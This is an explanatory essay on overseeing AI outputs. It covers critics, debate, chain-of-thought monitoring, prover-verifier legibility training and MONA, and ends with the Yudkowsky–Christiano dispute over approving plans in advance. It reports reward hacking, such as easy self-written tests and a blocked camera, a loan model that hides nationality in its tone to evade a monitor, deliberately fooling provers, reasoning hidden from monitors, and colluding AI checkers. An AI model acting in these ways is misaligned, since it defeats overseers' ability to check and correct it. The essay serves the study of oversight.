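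The research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, as one would expect from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Most participants were not specialists, and a contract lawyer would surely have caught more errors about contracts. But reviewers also lack specialist knowledge of outputs that are beyond their comprehension.

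Scepticism about AI may help somewhat. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's suggested labels for tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less corrected its suggestions more often. They changed some labels that had been right, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables had no effect on how people treated its suggestions for the next seven, so early mistakes did not make them more careful.

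The AI's wording may matter too. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on an AI that expressed uncertainty. That helps only if the AI is uncertain when it is wrong.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in another AI's output and describes the ones it finds. The reviewer can then check specific claims instead of taking on a vague task, such as deciding whether a program has anything wrong with it. If a critic reports that the bank's payment program rounds half a cent the wrong way, the reviewer can send a payment that includes half a cent and see how the program rounds it.

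Early results were promising. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs in which people had planted bugs. Even on programs whose bugs nobody had planted, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

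More recent critics find faults that experts have missed in important software, such as the mistakes OpenAI's cybersecurity AI found in Lean's kernel in 2026.

Critics are less useful when they raise points that people can't easily settle. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them test its answer. When GPT-4 had translated a sentence about crying at a funeral into Lojban, for example, the list included looking up two Lojban verbs to see which means "cry". Experts judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of its questions was likely to point a layperson towards the right answer.

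The lists made no significant difference. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. In the first of two groups of recruits, people with lists did significantly worse, but this didn't happen in the second group, which had different instructions and a bonus for correct answers. Often fewer than half of the questions on a list were useful, so people may have spent much of their 20 minutes on the rest of the questions. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably ask better questions, but it would be advising people about harder outputs.

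A critic that finds no fault may have missed one. Developers could also make critics worse by training them on people's approval, since that would reward convincing complaints whether or not they are true.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed oversight by debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one, so that training AIs to win debates would favour the truth. Suppose one AI argues from 300 pages of accounts that a company can afford a new factory. Its opponent replies that the company has to repay a large loan next year and cites page 212, so the judge only has to read that page to check the reply.

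Debate has worked well in experiments where the debaters could point to specific passages as evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

The same researchers tried consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in consultancy agreed more often with stronger AIs and so became less accurate. Having an opponent therefore seems to help judges. But the judges in the debates also had genuine quotations, the kind of evidence Fok and Weld say people need.

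Debate may also help with questions that people already have opinions about. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after two AIs debated the claims than after consulting a single AI.

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues included a very short form of debate. Before discussing a question with the model, half the participants read its arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which wasn't a significant improvement. But they were more accurate when the model was wrong. Zachary Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 with weaker AI models as judges, though their judges did worse when the debater defending its own preferred answer was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy when the model was right.

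When a wrong approval could be disastrous and a wrong rejection would only waste time, a reviewer might still want arguments for both sides if they prevented some wrong approvals, even if they also caused more wrong rejections.

### Obfuscated arguments

The accounts example is easy because the opponent can point to the right page. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem: a dishonest AI can make a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find.

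For example, suppose two AIs debate whether a 250-digit number is prime, before a judge who can divide but can't follow more advanced mathematics. The number is actually the product of two secret 125-digit primes. The first AI claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 blocks and claims for each block that it contains no factor. If all 1,000 claims are true, the number is prime.

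The second AI has run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. But, as with RSA-250, finding the factors could take thousands of years of computing. If the second AI challenges a block at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. The first AI can then divide that block into 1,000 smaller ones. The second AI would have to guess correctly about 40 times in a row to reach a single division that the judge could check.

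The second AI could instead tell the judge that the argument has a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest AI could say the same about a correct argument for a number that really is prime. If the judge rejects every argument that draws this complaint, no long argument can succeed, but if the judge ignores the complaint, the first AI wins with a false claim.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims as before. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

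In the example, the estimator could give each block a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. With 1,000 blocks, those estimates are compatible with one block containing a factor, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without contradicting itself. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is badly wrong, but it can't, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. The dishonest AI therefore no longer benefits from a flaw that nobody can find.

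However, an honest prover can lose with the same kind of argument. If the number were prime, the estimator could still give every block a probability of 99.9%. The true figure would be 100%, but a prover can gain very little from correcting such a small error. The guarantee therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its steps are slightly off. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps fails is not stable.

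Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when a stable argument exists, the honest AI can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. This improves on the earlier rules, under which the honest AI might have needed thousands of years. But it isn't clear how many important truths have stable arguments. The result also relies on training that teaches the AIs to play well, and on the judge being right about the simplest claims. People may not meet that second condition, since the participants in these experiments often misjudged short questions.

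### The loss of visible reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety, because people and automated monitors can search the text for an intention to misbehave, though it adds that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. The text may not be faithful to the model's actual reasoning, but a model that can solve a hard problem only by writing down its steps can't easily leave out the important ones. For a plan of action, this text may be the most faithful explanation a reviewer can get.

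Models increasingly solve hard problems without it, according to a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tracks monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) describes as how well people can tell from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

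In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model doesn't need that long.

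Other researchers reached a similar result with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model did so well on the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

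According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

Written reasoning can also become less informative even when a model still produces plenty of it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed training rewards as one cause and lists others, including developers accidentally letting the reasoning affect a model's grade. In that case, training would reward reasoning that pleases the grader, much as Wen and colleagues' training rewarded arguments that pleased readers. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, quoted in The Stack, wrote that Astra also has greater control over what appears in its reasoning.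 Readers therefore have less reason to assume the text shows everything that mattered.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

If the AI had needed to work out the forty-step plan in writing, the manager could have searched the text for the point where it first considered asking for administrator rights. If it had written only about night-time repairs there, that would have been fairly good evidence that repairs were the real reason. But an AI that can do 40 minutes' worth of a student's thinking without writing anything might have decided to ask for those rights before the text began. The manager can still ask for its reasons afterwards and check whether they are good, but can't tell whether they are why the AI asked for the rights.

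## What requiring checkable outputs costs in capability

Developers can train a model to produce answers that people can check. A mathematics model can learn to set out its solution like a good textbook, and a coding agent can learn to choose a simple method over a faster one that is hard to follow. Models trained this way may get fewer answers right or take longer. This loss is called the legibility tax, and whether developers will accept it depends largely on its size.

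### Completeness and soundness

Checkability requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover is always right and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it.

In the notation of Kirchner and colleagues, slightly simplified, x is a problem, π(x) is the prover's solution to it, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 (rejected) to 1 (accepted). Let correct(x, z) be 1 if z reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. For every problem x:

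- Completeness: correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same family of models, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness alone is easy, because a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a wrong solution. It is also easy to accept every right solution by accepting everything, so the difficulty is in doing both. Even then, the definition doesn't cover what a prover from a more capable family could get past the verifier, and it counts a solution as correct if two mistakes happen to cancel out.

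### Training a prover against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer to grade-school word problems. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions became much harder to read. It started solving each question in several ways, and later in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

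OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging a highly trained model's solutions as judging those of less trained models. The 75 participants had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and made almost 16,000 judgments in total. They had the most trouble with problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where they most needed to catch mistakes. The time limit was a way to make easy problems hard to check, since most participants could presumably have worked out the answers themselves with ten minutes for each.

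The researchers then tried a prover-verifier game. The verifier was a much smaller model, which had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round had two phases:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the large model learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

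The verifier then trains on the new solutions in the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious nonsense, but later ones could contain just one hard-to-spot error. In one later example, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each of them pays $100. The only error is the division, which should give 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each.

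Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge, until they were as legible as the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people judge the solutions. This is the paper's most encouraging result because it suggests that developers could improve legibility without asking people to judge every solution.

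The checkable prover kept only half of the improvement that came from training for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for right answers.

### Was the tax worth paying?

Suppose people misjudge 10% of the checkable model's solutions and 20% of the other model's, roughly the doubling that OpenAI reports. Out of 1,000 solutions each, the checkable model gets 400 wrong and the other model gets 200 wrong, so people approve 40 wrong solutions from each. They also approve 540 correct solutions from the checkable model and 640 from the other. On these figures, reviewers would be better off with the model that is harder to read.

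The 10% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people misjudge right and wrong solutions equally often. Still, it suggests that greater accuracy can make up for lower legibility as long as the mistakes are not deliberate. The argument for accepting lower capability in exchange for checkable outputs is stronger when a model might deceive its reviewers. A model that scores well on ordinary problems could still give wrong answers only where they do the most damage, as with the payment program that diverts money for one reference number.

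The evidence for soundness in that situation is limited. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack their verifiers, and the attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't test every possible attacker. The Go program did well after nine rounds of attack and repair and then lost to a new opponent, which is a reason to take this limitation seriously.

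### Verifiers that are too weak or too strong

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One such prover was given a problem asking for the age of a man who is five times as old as his daughter. Its output was a long passage about "useful concepts" and "useful notations", with a final answer that the man had paid $385.

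Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved many problems, but people found its solutions hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both failures.

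If their explanation is right, a reviewer can be too far behind an AI for this kind of training to help. The experiment doesn't show how large a gap would be too large for people, because nobody can say where people fall on a scale of computing power. A chain of verifiers, each somewhat weaker than the last, might connect the AI to a person, but an error that one verifier missed could reach the person looking like an approved answer.

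How developers set the reward also matters. Training went worse when the researchers put more weight on the helpful prover being right and the sneaky prover being wrong. They think the two provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognizing the style instead of finding the error. Recognizing those styles would not help it check answers from an unfamiliar source.

The game also requires known answers. Kirchner and colleagues could reward correct solutions because they had the answer to every training problem. There may be no known answer for a reorganization plan or a new drug, so developers would have to hope that habits learned on school mathematics carry over. The researchers couldn't test this because they used only one set of problems.

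### One model to solve, another to translate

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that they might have overstated how much capability is lost by requiring clear outputs. Their prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, so every demand for clarity also limited its reasoning. Similarly, a mathematician who had to do all their rough work in publishable prose would probably prove fewer theorems.

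Kim and Lee separated solving problems from making the solutions checkable. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then trained a translator to turn the solver's work into something a small verifier could check, while a sneaky translator generated arguments for wrong answers. They also redefined completeness so that the verifier only has to accept correct solutions: if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1. This is more sensible because a model can fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to the rest.

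On 1,024 test problems, the translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both jobs | 22.3% |

The comparison with the combined method is less clear than it looks because that model could not do rough work before writing its checkable solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. The solver and translator were versions of a small model from 2023, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics.

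More importantly, they didn't test whether people could check the translations. They describe the later ones as shorter and more structured, but their own example shows why that isn't enough to make them checkable. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and answers 126. A reader can tell which is right only by doing the addition themselves, which is easy here but might not be in a longer proof. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this problem, in which reasoning can be coherent at each point and still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

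Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer. This is a much weaker standard than faithfully explaining the solver's reasoning, because their translator could replace the solver's argument with an unrelated one and still count as faithful. The translator also keeps the solver's answer when it is wrong. In the theoretical version of their game, it then tries to convince the verifier of something false, just as the sneaky translator does, so only the verifier can catch the error.

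None of this matters much for an arithmetic problem, where a sound argument is enough however the solver found the answer. It would matter to a manager who wants to know why an AI asked for administrator rights, because a translator could write an excellent justification citing night-time repairs, regardless of why the first model made the request.

The idea of separating the work from its presentation has some support elsewhere. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured how requiring a set format affects models' answers. Every open-weight (freely downloadable) model lost accuracy on average, and 72 of the 76 statistically significant effects were losses. Letting the model do the task first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Recent closed models lost almost none, which is a reason to expect a smaller legibility tax in newer models too. But format concerns only layout,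 and a well-formatted answer can still be impossible to check.

Other researchers try to keep the model's own reasoning readable, which a translator doesn't do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can make written reasoning more useful for predicting what a model will do, even in models where it had become less informative. It leaves open whether the improvement survives further training or attempts at evasion. The relationship between readable reasoning and capability is less clear. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), models' performance was only weakly and inconsistently related to how easy they were to monitor. One small model was highly monitorable after training on following instructions but performed substantially worse.

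### Do understandable models have to be less accurate?

Statisticians debated a similar trade-off long before language models could write proofs. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) compared two ways of making predictions, decision trees and random forests. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple questions that anyone can follow. Breiman once used one to explain delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges, and afterwards overheard one say he had known that a certain district was dragging its feet. A random forest grows a hundred or so different trees and combines their predictions by vote, which makes its reasoning very hard to follow.

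The forests made fewer mistakes than single trees. Their error rate was 3.4% rather than 12.4% in recognizing letters, and 2.9% rather than 5.9% for breast cancer. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity, and advised people to get accurate predictions first and then try to understand them.

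Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and past crimes are just as accurate.

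Complexity can also cause mistakes. If people enter 130 factors on each form and mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73). When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. The larger improvements came from seeing what a model was doing, which exposed faults in the data that the team could then correct.

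Her later explanation for this starts with Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this happens when outcomes are partly random. Nobody can predict exactly who will be arrested, for example, so many models end up nearly tied for best. If that group is large enough, it will probably include a simple model. She adds that Breiman's trees came from a 1984 method that didn't look for the best possible tree, and that computers can now find much better ones.

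Breiman's table fits this account fairly well. On the diabetes data, even the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time, and a single tree was wrong 25.3% of the time. The forest's big advantage was in recognizing letters, where there is nearly always a right answer.

Recent studies have found modest losses in capability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an interpretable model. The paper presents its results as inconclusive evidence against Rudin's view. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Interpretable rules settled 93.5% of cases, but the average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1% higher than with an opaque model. How much that increase matters depends on how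 many patients it affects.

Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small. Someone who needs a rule that fits on an index card may therefore have to give up some accuracy.

Rudin seems to be right about risk scores, and people who buy an opaque one should have to explain why a simple one won't do. Her argument is much less reassuring about proofs, programs and plans. She acknowledges that enormously complex networks dominate in language and vision, where the answer isn't random. Nobody has a three-rule model that can write a payment program. For such work, reviewers need to be able to check the output, because they almost certainly won't be able to check the model itself.

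### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

A developer can also restrict what a model learns to do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to train AI agents so that they don't learn long strategies people fail to understand.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that leads to the largest total reward, now and later:

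r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next, and so on, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The agent can therefore learn to take an early step that earns nothing if it sets up a large reward later. Under MONA, the agent learns only from the current step's immediate reward plus an approval score, which an overseer must give by estimating how useful the step will be without seeing the outcome.

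When an AI is trained on a reviewer's rating of each step, regardless of the final outcome, it can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the reviewer can see the point of.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where an agent could cheat over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made its programs look good. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate, thorough set of tests.

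In the second, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal the nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it praised a low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it stressed how little money was left over. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites.

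The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality. The other model scored higher only by using nationality, which it was supposed to ignore, but someone comparing the two scores would have concluded that oversight had reduced capability. Some of the apparent legibility tax may therefore be lost performance that nobody should have wanted.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. MONA led to no cheating and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

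That result relied on an overseer that always identified the right move. When Heath replaced it with a program that had to learn what to approve, the best version still didn't cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. These trial runs used at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might help a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues had also tested a fallible overseer by adding random errors to its approval scores, which made the agent behave as intended less consistently. Even with large errors, the agent could still do well without cheating if they let it learn from rewards a suitable number of steps ahead.

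The overseer also has to judge actions without looking at their results. In one version of the loan test, the approval score was based on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it finished the decision, and the cheating returned. MONA is in this sense the opposite of outcome-only review, because the overseer approves an action only if it looks sensible beforehand.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It also doesn't stop an overseer from approving a harmful step that looks useful. An AI trained this way would get no reward for what administrator rights later allowed it to do, so it would have one less reason to ask for them. But if it asked anyway, an overseer might well agree that night-time repairs need them.

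### Accuracy, time and rejected options

Researchers have measured lost accuracy more often than any other drawback of requiring checkable outputs. Good evidence shows that forcing one model to solve and explain problems at once made it worse at school mathematics in 2024. This evidence doesn't show that today's models would lose 20 percentage points, and Kim and Lee's result suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. For risk scores and similar predictions, the loss is often between zero and a few per cent.

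Slower or more expensive work is harder to avoid. A translator has to run each time a solver finishes. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power, which the paper calls a "monitorability tax". According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), an interpretable model can often match an opaque one, but specialists have to put in extra work to build it. Comprehension audits would also slow a company down while its staff learned what its agents had done. There is little doubt that this extra time and expense exists, but few studies have measured it.

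The third cost is that people reject good options because nobody can check them. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its foresight surprised the experts who would have had to approve it. When physicists simplified an AI-designed gravitational-wave detector to understand it, the detector lost half its sensitivity. These cases show that the loss can be large, but nobody knows how large it usually is. A rejected drug, for example, doesn't get the trial that would have shown how many patients it could cure. The harm avoided by rejecting a bad option goes unmeasured too.

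This uncertainty makes it hard to say how much capability would be lost under a general rule against uncheckable outputs. The rule would make no sense in Go, where the score is exact and a loss hurts nobody. But when plans could do permanent damage, a reviewer might reasonably reject many good ones to avoid approving a terrible one.

### What competition does to the tax

If one company's model solves 80% of problems and another's solves 60%, customers will see that the second fails twice as often. They are much less likely to notice that its answers are easier to check, at least until something goes wrong. If only one company accepts lower capability to make its outputs checkable, it may therefore lose customers to its competitors.

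Making a model easier to understand can hurt a company's business even when the model loses no capability. Rudin points out that a company can charge for each prediction made by a secret formula, but could hardly charge for three rules that a judge can memorize. She thinks only policy can solve this problem.

Some buyers would willingly give up some capability to get outputs they can check. A bank, for example, has good reason to accept a slower payment program that it can check, because the bank would bear much of the loss if money went missing. The incentive is weaker when the harm would fall on other people, as with a plan that makes a company more efficient but carries a small risk to the public.

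Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because those systems can do only limited harm and other safeguards have smaller drawbacks. That is reasonable advice, but it means that companies would have to start giving up AI strategies beyond human understanding when those strategies had become dangerous, which is probably also when they would be most profitable. Companies would accept this more easily if their competitors had to do the same. Drug companies put up with years of trials partly because no rival can legally skip them.

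## Whether a plan with unforeseeable effects can be approved in advance

Drug trials are useful because a drug acts on a few hundred patients much as it will on a million. Some plans allow no such trial because people must carry them out in full or not at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, argues that nobody can make the most powerful plans safe by checking them beforehand. He makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

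Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, a single action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models. He doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. Several entries in his list together make this argument:

1. A plan that could change the world's course, and that people couldn't have devised themselves, relies on facts its reviewers don't know.
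2. Without those facts, reviewers can't work out all the plan's effects.
3. Reviewers can safely approve a plan only if they can work out all its effects.

So people can't make such a plan safe by checking it before they carry it out.

Yudkowsky adds that people could foresee every effect of an AI's plans only if the AI were much weaker than they are in the relevant field, and that they couldn't do this even for an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. He thinks people could solve the wider problem of making AI safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to get only one try at the point where failure kills everyone.

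### Facts the plan reveals and facts it doesn't

According to Yudkowsky, the AI must know at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result people want. If premise 1 means only this, it is true almost by definition, because people who already knew such a series wouldn't need the AI to find it. But a reviewer can learn this by reading the plan. For example, someone who has forgotten the combination to their safe can't open it, but once a locksmith writes down the numbers, they know that dialling them will open the safe.

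Premise 2 therefore needs facts that the plan itself doesn't reveal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines eleventh-century people who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. Its pump compresses a gas, which heats up, gives off that heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. The liquid then expands and evaporates indoors, which makes it cold. In *AGI Ruin*, he moves the example to the thirteenth century and calls such a device "magic" from its viewers' perspective.

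Nobody knows how many AI plans will resemble the air conditioner. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) thinks that AIs may transform the world through speed and low cost well before they understand much that people don't, and that their science may proceed in ways familiar to human scientists. Experts followed an AI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and improved on it, but mathematicians have not yet absorbed AI's machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

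Even a plan that relies only on familiar facts can have effects that nobody foresees, because people only partly understand the world it will affect. The members of a town council may all know what a bypass is and still be wrong about which shops it will ruin. Premise 2 is therefore probably true of almost any large plan, whoever wrote it. If premise 3 were also true, people could approve hardly any large plans.

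### Teachers and critics

Reviewers can sometimes learn the facts they lack. A visitor to the thirteenth century could compress air in a closed tube quickly enough to light tinder, and let a drop of alcohol evaporate from someone's hand to show that evaporation cools the skin. After a few weeks of such lessons, a bright pupil might well understand why an air conditioner blows cold air.

The pupil might still not know that the gas is poisonous. A pupil can understand why a plan works without knowing how it could do harm, and can't easily tell what a teacher has left out. If the AI that wrote the plan is also the teacher, it decides what the pupil is taught. Even an honest AI might not be able to teach everything it knows. Christiano acknowledges that training might produce opaque models of the world much more efficiently than anything like human science could, so AIs would know things that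 people don't, even if the AIs tried to teach them.

A second AI could point out consequences that the first one left out. People may find these much easier to confirm than to discover, as with bugs in code. If the second AI warned that an air conditioner's seals wear out, the reviewers could open an old unit and look.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can rely on sufficiently advanced AIs to check each other. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks it. If each can verify the other's commitments, the designer can promise the checker half the universe in return for approval. Christiano replies that developers don't have to rely on what AIs want, because they can keep training until they find one that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. He also thinks early AIs will be too messy for one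 to verify another's commitments by reading its code.

Christiano's answer seems right for objections people can test, because developers can reward the ones that prove correct. It is less convincing for an objection such as "this plan will start a war in ten years". A critic could also perform well throughout its training and keep quiet in the one case that mattered. Christiano himself says an AI might tamper with people's sensors in ways they wouldn't recognize even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time.

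### Ruling out the worst effects

Premise 3 is too strong. Nobody works out all the effects of a new railway, or of a decision not to build one. Yudkowsky's standard of success is also much lower than the premise suggests. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI that completed some pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A reviewer who shared this standard could ignore nearly all of a plan's effects if they had good reason to think none of them would kill everyone.

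People can sometimes work out the limits of the harm a plan could do without foreseeing what will happen. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Knowing this requires an understanding of how the computer is connected to the world, but no skill at chess.

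A reviewer's confidence would be misplaced if the computer had a connection nobody knew about. Yudkowsky imagines a game-playing program that makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A search process has already produced a circuit that worked by picking up radio signals from nearby computers.

A better version of premise 3 would therefore be that reviewers can safely approve a plan only if they can rule out disastrous effects. This makes the argument less sweeping, because reviewers may not know why a plan works and still know enough to limit what it can destroy. The limits are hardest to set for the plans that worry Yudkowsky most, because a pivotal act has to affect the whole world. He says that nothing powerful enough to stop every other AI developer could be safe merely because it was weak.

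### Christiano's reply and Wentworth's rejoinder

Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it doesn't match practical experience in research and development, where verification is much easier than generation "in virtually every domain". He makes this remark briefly, in a list that he describes as mostly stated without argument.

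Much of the experience Christiano appeals to comes from trying things out. An engineer can find out whether a new chip works by switching it on. Yudkowsky is talking about checks made before anyone acts, so this experience counts against him only if people can try a plan on a small scale first. Christiano also argues that checking a plan is easier than devising it, but checking could take a thousandth of the effort and still be more than the reviewers can manage.

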